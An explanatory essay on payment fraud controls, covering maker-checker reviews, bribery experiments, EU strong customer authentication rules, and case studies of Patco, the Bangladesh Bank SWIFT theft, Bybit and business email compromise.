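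A bank could face the same problem if its makers become careless because they know a checker will review their work. In the earlier example with shared errors, the checker lets through 55% of the maker's errors. The bank is still better off with the checker unless the maker's error rate rises from 1% to more than about 1.8%. Modest loafing would therefore reduce the benefit without cancelling it, but with a weaker checker, a much smaller increase in the maker's error rate would cancel it.

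The bank's records would not show any of this. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, warns that a documented check is not necessarily independent or attentive. In a payment system, a checker who studies the invoice for five minutes and one who clicks "approve" after two seconds leave the same log entry, except for the time. To tell them apart, a bank has to test its checkers, for example by planting errors as the nursing trial did.

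Westbrook would end mandatory double-checking and let nurses decide when they need a second opinion. She cites an American intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk drugs and saw no increase in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. Serious drug errors are rare, though, so a study of this size could miss a small increase. Voluntary checks also did better in the 2021 observations, where the odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it. Those nurses may have asked for help with the doses that most needed it, or they may have been more careful to begin with.

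The proposal makes sense where everyone is trying to avoid mistakes. A bank can't adopt it in full, because an employee who is stealing wouldn't ask for a second opinion. But it could keep the mandatory check for large payments and let makers ask for a check on payments below the threshold when something looks odd.

### Two people and a bribe

The case for maker-checker as a defense against dishonest employees seems simple. If one official in four would accept a bribe, and the briber needs two to agree, both should accept only about one time in sixteen.

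Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this reasoning with 192 participants at the University of Munich. A player acting as a client could offer a bribe to an official, who could reject it, accept it and do nothing in return, or accept it and grant a favour. The favour was worth 16 units to the client and cost the official 4 and the public 24, a loss borne by other participants or by a medical charity. Participants played ten rounds with the same partners, for real money.

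In some groups a single official decided, and in others two officials had to agree. If the two disagreed, they learned of each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If that didn't produce agreement, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could block the deal by sticking to the honest choice.

With one official, 25% of possible deals ended in a corrupt favour. With two officials, the figure was 47% when each received a full bribe and 42% when they had to split one. In the full-bribe version, the two officials initially disagreed about the favour in 32% of cases, and in 73% of those the honest one gave way. Only about 12% of the statements in their messages mentioned the effect on other people. Schikora concludes that pairs were better than individuals at working out how to sustain a profitable relationship with the briber.

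The experiment shows that two people who have both been offered money do not necessarily resist it better than one. This is a serious warning about collusion, but the experiment left out much of what deters collusion in a bank. Nobody could report a colleague or go to prison, and the second official received an offer automatically. A real thief would have to approach the checker, who might call the police.

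Whether the people sharing a decision can talk to each other seems to matter a great deal. In an experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2018), two people on the briber's side, who could not talk to each other, had to agree before a bribe could be paid. The rule made no difference when the game lasted one round, but it reduced bribery when the game was repeated. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) noted that the earlier studies in which the principle failed, including one in China and Germany with groups of three, had all let people talk. Horten then ran an experiment with 177 participants in which two officials faced the same bribe, with or without thirty seconds of online chat beforehand.

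Individually, the officials accepted 50% of the bribes when they could not chat and 52% when they could. They both accepted the same bribe in 25% of cases without the chat, as expected from two independent decisions at 50%, and in 41% of cases with it. Talking hardly changed how willing each official was to take a bribe, but it weakened the control by helping them make the same choice. The size of the effect is uncertain because Horten's work is a student seminar paper and the participants received snacks instead of cash. Participants had a new partner in every round, which suggests that collusion does not need a long acquaintance.

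A bank worried about collusion could assign each payment to a random checker and hide the checker's identity from the maker. But the checker could then no longer ask the maker directly why a supplier has a new account number, and questions like that catch honest mistakes. As a compromise, the bank could let the checker ask through the payment system, which would hide both names and record the exchange for an auditor.

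## Step-up authentication for riskier payments

A checker can compare a payment with its invoice, but can't tell from the screen whether it was really the clerk who entered it. Step-up authentication addresses that problem for both companies and consumers. The bank accepts ordinary proof of identity, such as a password, for routine payments and asks for stronger proof when a payment looks risky.

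### How a bank scores a payment

Suppose someone uses a card to spend €180 at an online shop. Before approving the payment, the bank's software does the following.

1. It collects the amount, the payee, the time, the device and the location.
2. It compares these with the customer's past payments and with known frauds.
3. It combines the results into a single score.
4. If the score is below a threshold, it lets the payment through. Otherwise it asks for a second factor, such as a fingerprint in the bank's app.

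The European Commission's 2018 regulation requires the software to consider at least the payment amount, stolen credentials, known fraud scenarios, signs of malware, and abnormal use of any device or software that the bank supplied.

A bank can score a payment by starting from the average fraud rate and adjusting it for each warning sign. Suppose one online card payment in 1,500 is fraudulent, and a payment comes from a device the bank has never seen. If new devices are used in 60% of frauds and 3% of genuine payments, they are 20 times as common in fraud, and the odds rise to about 1 in 75. If the customer also seems to be in an unusual country, a sign five times as common in fraud, the odds rise to 1 in 15. Multiplying exaggerates the risk when the signs tend to occur together, as they do for a customer who buys a new phone on holiday. A bank can correct for this by fitting the weight given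 to each sign to its past payments.

The score is an estimate of p in the break-even rule p × L × d > c. Suppose the second factor stops 90% of fraud and costs the bank 20 cents per payment, mostly because some genuine customers abandon their purchase. For an average €180 payment, asking for it would prevent about 11 cents in expected fraud losses, which is less than it costs, so the bank should let the payment through. For the same payment from a new device, it would prevent about €2, so the bank should ask.

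European law instead requires strong customer authentication (SCA) for electronic payments by default, though a low risk score can exempt a payment. The difference matters most when a bank knows little about a customer. A bank that asks for more proof only after a warning sign will let an unfamiliar payment through if nothing looks wrong, whereas under the EU rule it needs a reason to think the payment is safe before it can skip SCA.

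### A code that works for one payment

SCA draws on three kinds of factor: something the payer knows, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The Commission's regulation requires that a breach of one factor not weaken the others. This is difficult when a phone both stores the password and produces the code, so the regulation requires separate secure environments inside the device. If an attempt fails, the bank must not reveal which factor was wrong, since a thief who learned that the password was right could concentrate on the rest. The bank must block further attempts, at least temporarily, after no more than five consecutive failures.

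Two-factor authentication gives good evidence that the customer is present, but it doesn't show which payment they meant to approve. Malware on a laptop could wait for the customer to enter a valid code and then use it for a different payment. An EU rule called dynamic linking guards against this by making the code valid only for the amount and payee that the bank showed the customer. The regulation doesn't specify a method, but a typical design works as follows.

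1. The bank's app displays "€180" and the name of the shop.
2. The customer approves with a fingerprint, and the app calculates a code from the amount, the payee, a one-time number and a secret key stored in the phone.
3. The bank calculates the code it would expect for the payment it is about to execute, and compares the two.

If malware has changed the payee or turned €180 into €1,800, the codes don't match and the bank rejects the payment. The bank also accepts each code only once. Dynamic linking ties a consumer's approval to the exact payment, just as maker-checker systems lock a clerk's entry so that any edit cancels the approval.

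The protection depends on an accurate display, because malware that controls the phone's screen could show the shop's name while requesting a code for a thief's account. The regulation therefore requires providers to protect the displayed details as well as the code. It is looser about batches, where a single code is tied to the total and the list of payees. If a company approved €100,000 of wages this way and someone then moved €5,000 from one listed employee to another, the code would still be valid under the wording of the rule.

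### The exemption for low-risk payments

The transaction risk analysis exemption lets a payment provider skip SCA on remote payments, mainly those made online, if three conditions hold. The provider's real-time analysis must find no warning signs, such as an abnormal location or a known fraud scenario. The amount must be within a limit. The provider's fraud rate must be no higher than a reference rate, which is lower for higher limits. The limits apply to card payments and to credit transfers, in which the payer sends money directly from a bank account.

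| Largest payment the provider may exempt | Highest permitted fraud rate, cards | Highest permitted fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider divides the value of its fraudulent remote payments over 90 days by the value of all its remote payments of the same type. It must count fraud even if it later recovers the money. If a provider handles €200 million of online card payments in a quarter and €100,000 of them are fraudulent, its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it may exempt payments of up to €250.

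If fraud then rises to €140,000 on the same turnover, the rate becomes 0.07%. The provider must immediately report this to its regulator and explain how it plans to bring the rate down. If the rate is still above 0.06% in the next quarter, the provider must stop exempting payments between €100 and €250. It can resume these exemptions only after a quarter within the limit. Auditors must check the provider's method and figures every year.

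Multiplying each rate by its limit gives the expected fraud loss on the largest payment in the tier, assuming exempted payments are as risky as the provider's average. For credit transfers, this loss is 1.5 cents at €100 and 2.5 cents at both €250 and €500. It stays roughly constant, as the break-even rule would suggest for a check with a fixed cost. For cards, the expected loss is 13, 15 and 5 cents at the same limits, so the table is much stricter about the largest card payments.

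The exemption also helps against thieves who stay just below a fixed threshold, because fraud on unchecked payments counts towards the provider's fraud rate and eventually lowers its threshold.

However, the rate covers payments with SCA as well as those without. Suppose 80% of a provider's payments by value go through SCA, with a fraud rate of 0.02%, and the other 20% are exempt, with a rate of 0.2%. The overall rate is 0.056%, which qualifies for the €250 tier even though the rate on exempt payments is more than three times the reference rate. Providers must record fraud separately for each exemption and make the figures available to regulators, so a supervisor could find this by checking them.

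A card payment usually involves two providers, the shop's and the cardholder's. According to an answer from the EBA, only the provider that applies the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate, because neither provider knows the other's rate. The shop's provider can therefore request an exemption based on its own fraud rate, even if the rate at the cardholder's bank is too high.

### Fraud with and without strong authentication

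The best figures on how these rules perform are in the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), which the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB) compiled from data reported by payment providers. It covers the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, where fraud came to €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

In 2024, the fraud rate on card payments within the EEA was twice as high without SCA as with it. For card payments to recipients whose provider was outside the EEA, the rate without SCA was three times as high by value and four times as high by number. The overall fraud rate on these payments, for which the law may not require SCA, was about 17 times the rate on domestic card payments.

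SCA alone cannot explain the seventeenfold gap. Payments outside the EEA had much higher fraud rates even when they went through SCA, so something else about them attracts fraud. If the threefold gap measures the effect of SCA outside the EEA, SCA could explain a factor of three at most, which would leave a factor of nearly six to other causes.

The twofold gap within the EEA is harder to interpret because it combines in-person and online payments. The fraud rate was 0.091% for remote card payments, 13 times the 0.007% rate for in-person payments. Many payments without SCA are contactless purchases in shops, where fraud is rare, and these lower the average fraud rate for payments without SCA. For online payments alone, the benefit of SCA might well be more than twofold. But thieves also look for payments that will skip SCA, and if every payment required it, some thieves would switch to another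 kind of fraud.

For credit transfers the pattern was reversed, and there was more fraud on transfers that had gone through SCA than on exempted ones. The EBA and ECB attribute this to selection, since providers apply SCA to larger and riskier transfers and exempt safe ones, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts. Suppose that without SCA, fraud would affect 10 in every 100,000 risky transfers and 1 in every 100,000 safe ones. If a bank applies SCA only to the risky transfers and prevents 70% of the fraud on them, 3 in every 100,000 are still fraudulent. That is three times the rate for exempted transfers, even though SCA prevented most of the fraud on the risky ones.

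The fraud rates for individual exemptions suggest which tiers are too generous. Fraud on transfers to trusted beneficiaries, the payees on a customer's approved list, was about 0.004%, against 0.001% for all credit transfers. The regulation sets no maximum amount for this exemption, so if a thief persuades a customer to add an account, that one approval can cover many large payments. This is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the higher rate, because remote card payments to trusted beneficiaries had a fraud rate of only 0.02–0.03% in 2024, well below the average for remote card payments.

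Remote card payments that providers exempted from strong customer authentication (SCA) after a risk analysis had a fraud rate of 0.08–0.09%, close to the 0.091% average for all remote card payments. The scoring may have picked out safer payments, with the lack of SCA cancelling the advantage, or it may have barely distinguished safe payments from risky ones. Neither explanation can be ruled out, because the average includes payments with SCA. In either case, a low risk score did not guarantee unusually low fraud.

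Among remote card payments without SCA, fraud rates were highest, at 0.16–0.18%, in a residual category that providers classed as outside the SCA rules. This category made up about a quarter of those payments. Some payments do belong there, such as those where one provider is outside the EEA, but the EBA and ECB want further investigation into whether providers apply the rules correctly. A provider that wrongly puts a payment in this category avoids SCA without meeting the conditions for any exemption.

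### Customers who approve the fraud themselves

Manipulation of the payer, in which a fraudster deceives the customer into making the payment, accounted for 74% of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. In a typical case, a caller who claims to be from the bank persuades the customer to move money to a "safe" account. The app shows the correct amount and payee, and the customer approves the transfer with their own fingerprint. SCA and dynamic linking have both worked as intended, because they check who is approving which payment, not whether the customer's reason for paying is true. The EBA (2025) concludes that SCA remains effective against the fraud it was designed for, and that criminals have turned to payments exempt from SCA and to manipulating customers.

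The EU's new Payment Services Regulation adds controls that do not depend on identity. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), a European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December 2026, and the final vote is due on 14 December. Banks will have to check that the payee's name matches the account number for every credit transfer, as euro-area banks already do for transfers in euros. Customers will be able to set their own payment limits, and a request by app or phone to raise one will take effect only after a delay, four hours by default. Customers can switch off the delay, but that change is also delayed.

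The delay gives a victim time to hang up, think and perhaps talk to someone, which another fingerprint check would not. It won't help when the thief asks for less than the existing limit. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. PwC (2026) expects most of the accompanying technical standards within 12 to 18 months of that date, so the reference rates in the table above may also change.

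### Ocean Bank's one-dollar threshold

An American case shows how a bank can weaken a check by requiring it too often. Patco, a small construction company in Maine, used online banking at Ocean Bank mainly to pay its staff. It made these payments on Fridays, from the same computers and internet address, and the largest was $36,634.74.

*Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, describes a scoring system that Ocean Bank had bought to rate each login and payment from 0 to 1,000. If the score exceeded 750, the customer had to answer security questions chosen at the first login. A payment above a set amount triggered the same questions whatever its score. The bank set that amount at $100,000 in August 2007 and cut it to $1 in June 2008. It later argued that it had made the cut to target small frauds.

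In May 2009, someone used a Patco employee's password and security answers to send six payments to people the company had never paid. Patco's own payments had usually received risk scores between 10 and 214. The last column of the table shows how the bank's earlier settings would have treated the thief's payments.

| Date in May 2009 | Amount | Risk score | Security questions under the old $100,000 rule? |
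|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $56,594 | 790 | Yes, because of the score |
| 8 | $115,620 | – | Yes, because of the amount |
| 11 | $99,068 | 720 | No |
| 12 | $91,959 | 563 | No |
| 13 | $113,647 | 785 | Yes, for both reasons |
| 14 | $111,963 | – | Yes, because of the amount |

The payments totalled $588,851. The software flagged them as unusual, but nobody at the bank read its reports. Patco learned of the theft only because some of the account numbers were invalid, so the bank mailed one of the company's owners a notice of the returned payments. The notice arrived on 13 May, six days after the first payment. The bank blocked or recovered about $243,000.

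The lower threshold extended the questions to two payments that would not have triggered them before, but it also made the answers much easier to steal. Under the old rule, Patco's payroll was too small and too regular to trigger the questions, so its staff would rarely have typed the answers. Under the new one, they typed them for every payment, at least weekly for eleven months. A keylogger, a program that records keystrokes, that stayed on a computer for four weeks would be certain to capture answers typed every week, but would have only about a 4% chance of capturing answers typed once in two years.

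The change would also have been a problem even if nobody had stolen the answers, because every payment now triggered the same questions, whether its risk score was 10 or 790. The bank had in effect put all payments in one tier, with no stronger check for suspicious ones. The court wrote that the $1 rule had deprived the scoring system of its "core functionality".

In July 2012 the court held that the bank's security was not commercially reasonable, the standard it had to meet to pass the loss to its customer. The court stressed that it was relying on the combination of failures rather than any single one. The bank had raised the risk of theft, ignored its own warnings and applied one threshold to all its customers, although the law required it to consider each customer's circumstances. According to Mintz's *The Tale of Two Banks* (2012), the bank settled that November for about $390,000,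 which covered Patco's remaining loss and interest.

It is still unclear how the thief got the answers. Patco's consultant found traces of Zeus, a type of banking malware, but the scan deleted the key needed to find out what the malware might have recorded. The case is therefore good evidence that the $1 rule created a foreseeable danger, but weaker evidence that it caused this theft.

The danger of asking often also depended on the kind of check. A security answer stays valid for years, so every use is another chance to steal it. A code from a hardware token expires within seconds, and a dynamically linked code works only for the payment it was issued for, so a bank can ask for either often without exposing a reusable secret. Frequent requests could still teach customers to approve payments without reading the details, which would help fraudsters who call and ask them to move money to a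 "safe" account. The bank would also still need a stronger check for the payments with the highest risk scores. Ocean Bank began reviewing those by hand in late 2009 and adopted a policy of calling the customer when a payment looked unusual for that customer.

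## Forged and disguised payment instructions at Bangladesh Bank and Bybit

The thief in the Patco case got in with a stolen password and security answers. In February 2016, thieves used similar methods against Bangladesh's central bank, requesting $951 million from its dollar reserves at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They got away with $81 million.

The orders travelled over SWIFT, a network that about 11,000 financial institutions use to send each other payment instructions. SWIFT carries only the messages. The bank that receives an order decides whether to act on it and, if it does, moves the money.

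### Thirty-five orders before a weekend

The fullest account of the theft is a Reuters investigation by Das and Spicer. By late January, intruders had the credentials of a SWIFT operator at Bangladesh Bank and were making short test logins. Their first payment order reached New York just before 10 a.m. on Thursday 4 February. It was evening in Dhaka, most of the staff had gone home, and the Bangladeshi weekend began the next day. Another 34 orders followed within four hours. (The bank's own legal complaint, quoted in the New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2023), counts 36 orders in all.)

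The New York Fed rejected all 35 orders because they did not name the correspondent banks, the intermediaries that would pass the money on. *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) reports that the thieves corrected and resent all of them later that day. This time the Fed paid five. One sent $20 million to a supposed foundation in Sri Lanka, and four sent $81 million to accounts in individuals' names at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines. The Fed held the other 30, worth $850 million.

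### The checks along the way

SWIFT's authentication checked whether an order came from Bangladesh Bank's system under valid credentials. The fraudulent orders all passed, but a valid message does not prove that the account holder intended the payment. Authentication is strong evidence that an order did not come from a forger without credentials. Once thieves control the operator's computer, however, fraudulent and genuine orders both pass, so passing does not make an order less likely to be fraudulent.

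The formatting check tested whether an order contained the information needed to carry it out. It delayed the whole theft by a few hours, but the thieves only had to fill in the missing names to pass it. The Fed's stated policy allowed staff to query a customer after a "fatal formatting error", yet Das and Spicer describe no query before the second batch arrived.

Sanctions screening compared the names in each payment order with lists of people, companies and ships that Americans are barred from paying. The Philippine accounts were at RCBC's Jupiter branch, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under sanctions against Iran. The match was a coincidence, and screening would have missed the theft if the branch had had a different name.

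Deutsche Bank stopped the $20 million payment it was routing to Sri Lanka because someone had misspelled "foundation". Kabir (2023) adds in *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist* that the receiving bank, Pan Asia Bank, had already noticed that the sum was unusually large for Sri Lanka and referred it to Deutsche Bank. This was the only check that saved money after the Fed had paid it out, and it did not stop the four Philippine payments.

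The Fed also sent Bangladesh Bank a confirmation after each payment, so that the bank could spot any payment it did not recognise. But the confirmations went to the system the thieves controlled, and their malware had disabled the printer. An official who came in on Friday found no printouts, assumed an ordinary printer fault and went home.

The Fed's questions about the payments went over SWIFT too, and weekends in three countries did the rest.

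| February 2016 | New York Fed | Bangladesh Bank | RCBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 | Pays five orders, holds 30, asks about 12 | Most staff have gone home | – |
| Friday 5 | Reviews the account, sends two more queries | Weekend; printer not working | Has the money |
| Saturday 6 | Weekend | Staff discover the theft and send emails and a fax, without reply | Weekend |
| Monday 8 | Reports by evening that it has alerted the correspondent banks | Restores its SWIFT link and asks for the money back | Public holiday |
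| Tuesday 9 | – | – | Opens, and most of the money leaves |

Staff in Dhaka had found an email address and telephone numbers on the Fed's website, but the Fed monitored them only on weekdays. Bangladesh Bank alleges that about $58.2 million, or 72% of the stolen money, left the RCBC accounts after the holiday, so a working emergency number might have saved most of it. Bangladesh Bank also alleges that RCBC froze the accounts on Friday evening and lifted the freeze 45 minutes later. RCBC denies being part of any conspiracy.

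Nobody answered the Fed's questions about the 30 held orders either, but this caused no loss because the Fed left them unpaid.

### Why the Fed held the other 30

The New York Fed gave its explanation in a letter to Congresswoman Carolyn Maloney, which The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role* quotes. On Thursday afternoon, the sanctions filter flagged several orders from a batch of 30. An employee reviewed them together, and the Fed judged the activity potentially suspicious. Das and Spicer's sources agree that a sanctions alarm was decisive and trace it to the word "Jupiter", but place that discovery in the fuller review on Friday. One source called it a "total fluke" that the Fed had not paid everything.

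Other accounts explain the hold differently. *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks* (Spicer and Finkle, 2016) cites banking sources who said that a typing error and an unusual number of payments to private recipients had alerted the Fed. American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says* describes an internal Bangladesh Bank document that attributes the hold to missing details about the beneficiaries.

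The Fed made the decision and gives the most detailed account, but it was defending itself at the time. The other two accounts may mix up separate events, since missing bank names stopped the first batch and a misspelling stopped the Sri Lankan payment later in the process. None of the three explains why the word "Jupiter" did not stop the four orders that the Fed paid, which also contained it. According to Bentley's source, some of the false names on those four orders also appeared on orders that the Fed held.

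By its own account, the Fed had no check designed to catch a forged order. It wrote in its letter that the steps after authentication exist to keep it from paying sanctioned recipients, not to protect customers from unauthorised transfers.

### A rule that would have held the payments

In the eight months to January 2016, Bangladesh Bank sent the Fed 285 payment orders, fewer than two per working day, and none paid an individual. On 4 February, the Fed received 35 orders in a few hours. They averaged $27 million, and most were for individuals. The figures for the earlier orders come from a source close to the bank, which had an interest in making the theft look obvious, and the Fed declined to comment on them.

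About $80 billion a day moved in and out of the Fed's foreign official accounts, according to Spicer and Finkle, so the thieves' requests totaled little more than 1% of a normal day's traffic. A single limit for all customers would have been too high to help, so the Fed needed limits based on each customer's history.

A cap of ten orders a day would have been more than five times Bangladesh Bank's average. If the cap counted only accepted orders, the five that the Fed paid would still have gone through. If it also counted rejected orders, it would have held the entire second batch.

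A simpler rule would have held any payment to an individual until the customer confirmed it. That would have stopped all four Philippine payments and none of the previous 285. Since none of those 285 went to individuals, the true rate of such payments is probably below about 1% (the 95% upper limit), so the rule would have caused at most four or five false alarms a year. The Sri Lankan payment went to an organisation, so catching it would have required another rule, such as a hold on large payments to new payees. The number of false alarms from that rule is harder to estimate because it depends on how many of the 285 went to new payees.

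Either rule needs software that acts before the money leaves, but former employees told Das and Spicer that the Fed usually looked for unusual patterns the day after a payment. The customer must also confirm by some route other than SWIFT, because thieves at the operator's terminal could have confirmed a request sent over SWIFT. The Fed has since set up a 24-hour hotline for its roughly 250 account holders.

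### The dispute over blame

In its first public statement, the New York Fed said it had followed normal procedures and that SWIFT had fully authenticated the orders, according to Reuters' *Here's How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016). Reuters' *Bangladesh Police Blame SWIFT for Mistakes That Allowed $81 Million Bank Heist* (2016) reports that Richard Dzina, a New York Fed executive, later said staff had "acted properly" because the thieves had valid credentials. In the letter to Maloney, the New York Fed added that it had no general policy of reconfirming orders and that customers were responsible for reading their confirmations.

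In an internal document, Bangladesh Bank called the five payments a "major lapse" by the New York Fed (Hackett, 2016, *Bangladesh Bank Says the New York Fed Had a 'Major Lapse'*). Its lawyer, Ajmalul Hossain, argued that once the Fed had doubts about payments it had already made, it should at least have asked the receiving banks to hold the money. His argument is strong for Friday 5 February, when the Fed was asking Dhaka about four of the paid orders and most of the money was still at RCBC.

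Bangladesh Bank's own security was poor. Police said it had no firewall and had connected its SWIFT computers with second-hand $10 switches. Police also blamed SWIFT's technicians for leaving the system open to remote access with a simple password, an allegation Reuters could not verify. SWIFT denied responsibility for how the bank had installed and run the system.

The Fed probably did follow its procedures, but that doesn't show that the procedures were adequate. Spicer and Finkle report that its security officials had considered this kind of attack for years and judged it unlikely, partly because nobody had ever cracked SWIFT's security software. The thieves had an operator's credentials, so they didn't need to crack it.

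### SWIFT's Customer Security Programme

SWIFT responded in 2016 with the Customer Security Programme, which sets minimum controls for the computers that banks connect to the network. Banks must separate those computers from their other systems, require a second factor at login, restrict administrators' powers and watch for unusual activity. Each year they must declare whether they comply, and since 2021 an independent assessor, who may be an internal auditor, has had to support the declaration. Banks can ask to see each other's declarations, which helps the New York Fed because it has no power to audit a foreign central bank.

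SWIFT also introduced two optional services that address the failures in this case. One sends a bank a daily summary of its payments through a separate channel, so staff can see them even if malware has hidden the local records. The other checks outgoing payments against rules the bank has chosen, such as limits for new payees, and can hold payments that break them.

The programme's effect is hard to measure because it covers all users, which leaves no comparison group, and because banks have little reason to publicise failed attacks. Thefts continued. In October 2017, thieves sent false payment orders for about $60 million from Far Eastern International Bank in Taiwan. The bank recovered nearly all of the money.

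SWIFT reported in 2019 that the typical fraudulent order had shrunk from as much as tens of millions of dollars to between $250,000 and $2 million. Banks may have become better at stopping large orders, or thieves may have learned to stay below the banks' thresholds. Stopping large orders would be a gain, since stealing $81 million in payments of $1 million takes 81 orders instead of four.

### Recovery and lawsuits up to 2026

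Bangladesh Bank got back the $20 million sent to Sri Lanka. Philippine authorities recovered about $15 million of the rest from a casino owner, and $66.4 million is still missing, according to a Bengali-language report by the news site bdnews24.com (2026). Kabir puts the recovery at $18 million. He notes that American prosecutors have linked the theft to the North Korean government, and that the Philippine central bank gave RCBC the largest fine it had ever issued.

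Bangladesh Bank began its legal action in New York in 2019. In January 2023 the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, refused to dismiss the case against RCBC. An appeals court later removed three of the claims and four individual defendants but let the rest continue, according to The Daily Star's *NY court allows BB’s lawsuit over reserve heist to proceed*. In February 2026 the two sides were still disputing evidence, and the trial court criticised RCBC's lawyer for making more than 400 objections during one witness's testimony. The case was still open on 21 April, when the trial court ordered some of the documents sealed.

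A court in Bangladesh ordered the seizure of $81 million from RCBC in September 2025, according to *Court orders seizure of $81mn from Philippines' RCBC* (2025). Investigation sources described a draft charge sheet against 64 people, according to the newspaper দৈনিক নয়া দিগন্ত (*আতিউরসহ অভিযুক্ত ৬৪ জন*, June 2026). But on 25 November the police missed the deadline for their investigation report for the hundredth time, and the court gave them until 30 December.

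### Bybit's falsified display

No authorised person at Bangladesh Bank had seen the forged orders. In February 2025, thieves tricked authorised people at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, into approving a disguised payment instruction. The thieves took about $1.5 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea.

Bybit kept the money in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay on devices without an internet connection. Any transfer needed approval from several people, each with a separate key. On 21 February, they approved what looked like a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets. The signers reviewed transactions on a web page supplied by an outside company, and the thieves had tampered with it. According to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, all of the signers saw the correct address. But the instruction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

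Every signature was genuine, but the signers, who held separate keys, all relied on the same page. Their errors were therefore as closely correlated as those of Citibank's three approvers, and a tenth signer looking at that page would probably have approved the transfer too. Dynamic linking, which ties an approval to the payment shown on the screen, has the same weakness when the screen shows false details. The signers' devices displayed some of the real instruction, but in a form that few people could read.

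A better check would have been a separate program, from a different supplier and on a different computer, that translated the instruction into plain language before anyone signed. The thieves would then have had to falsify two displays in the same way. Bybit could also have assigned risk tiers by what an instruction does. Software that read the instruction itself would have found that it changed who controlled the wallet, which a routine transfer should not do, and could have blocked it or delayed it for a day. Splitting the money evenly among ten wallets would have limited the loss from a single mistaken approval to about $150 million, and the thieves would have had to deceive the signers again to take money from each of the other wallets.

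Nobody could recall the money once it had left. Two months later, Zhou said that exchanges and other companies had frozen about 4% of it.

A telephone call to Bangladesh Bank would have exposed the forged payment orders, because no official there had sent them. At Bybit, the signers would have truthfully told a caller that they had approved the transfer. A call would have helped there only if the caller had read the real instruction and told the signers what it did.

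## Impersonated executives and deceived approvers

Bybit's thieves had to tamper with a web page to get authorized people to approve a false transfer, but often an email is enough. In business email compromise, staff receive a message that seems to come from an executive or a supplier, and they pay a thief through the company's own payment procedure. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 such complaints in 2025, with losses of about $3.05 billion, or $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost more. The FBI's figure for losses in 2017 was $675 million, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *SEC Issues Report on Cybersecurity Internal Controls* (2018), though some of the increase may come from more victims reporting.

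### False executives and false suppliers

*New SEC Cyber Report Puts Spotlight On Accounting Controls* (Garvey, Davis-Denny and colleagues, 2018) gives an invented example. Late on a Friday, a clerk at a company called Forevernet gets an email from "forevemet.com", with an "m" in place of the "rn". The sender poses as the chief financial officer, claims to have agreed a foreign deal, and asks the clerk to send $1.295 million before the close of business. An outside lawyer copied on the email supplies the account details, and the clerk sends the money. The thief only had to register a domain name and look up who works in finance, without breaking into any system.

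Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues describe the supplier version, which takes more work, in *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*.

1. The thief breaks into a real supplier's email account.
2. Writing as the supplier, the thief asks the customer's purchasing staff about orders and unpaid invoices.
3. The thief sends them a doctored invoice with a new bank account, and asks them to update the supplier's details.
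4. The purchasing staff pass the new details to the accounting department, which changes its records.
5. The accounting department pays what the company owes into the thief's account.

Here the email address is genuine and the company does owe the money. Checking the sender's name closely won't reveal the fraud, and the company may not learn of it until the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

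### Why another approver may not help

A convincing forged request can mislead every approver in the same way, just as a shared error misled all three of Citibank's approvers. If a thief wrote the invoice, comparing the payment with it won't reveal the fraud, no matter how many people check.

To catch the fraud, someone has to ask whether the executive or supplier really made the request. A fraudster posing as an executive usually discourages this by emailing the employee about an acquisition that must close within days and asking them to keep it from colleagues. Companies do keep acquisitions secret, so the request for secrecy is believable, but it also stops the employee from asking a colleague who would know that there is no acquisition.

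Seniority makes matters worse by reversing the usual direction of approval. Normally a junior employee proposes a payment and a manager decides. When the request seems to come from an executive, the decision appears to have been made already, and everyone below may think their job is just to carry it out.

An employee who does make enquiries may check the wrong thing. According to Downes and colleagues, the emails generally named real law firms and lawyers but gave contact details that led to an accomplice. Looking up the lawyer would have confirmed only that the lawyer existed. The law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn describes a fraud against the software company Medidata in which a clerk received an email with the president's name, email address and photograph in the "From" field. The email told her to expect a call from a lawyer, and a man then phoned to ask for a wire transfer. The call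 may have seemed to confirm the email, but it was part of the same fraud.

### The SEC's investigation of nine companies

In October 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the United States, published a report on nine companies that had fallen for one version or the other. Together they lost nearly $100 million, most of which they never recovered. Each lost at least $1 million, and two lost more than $30 million.

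Hunton Andrews Kurth explain that the companies' procedures required set levels of authorization for payments, management approval for outgoing wires and verification of changes to suppliers' details. But employees interpreted the rules to mean that an electronic message was sufficient. A clerk who needs management approval for a payment can easily conclude that an email from the chief executive requesting the payment counts as approval.

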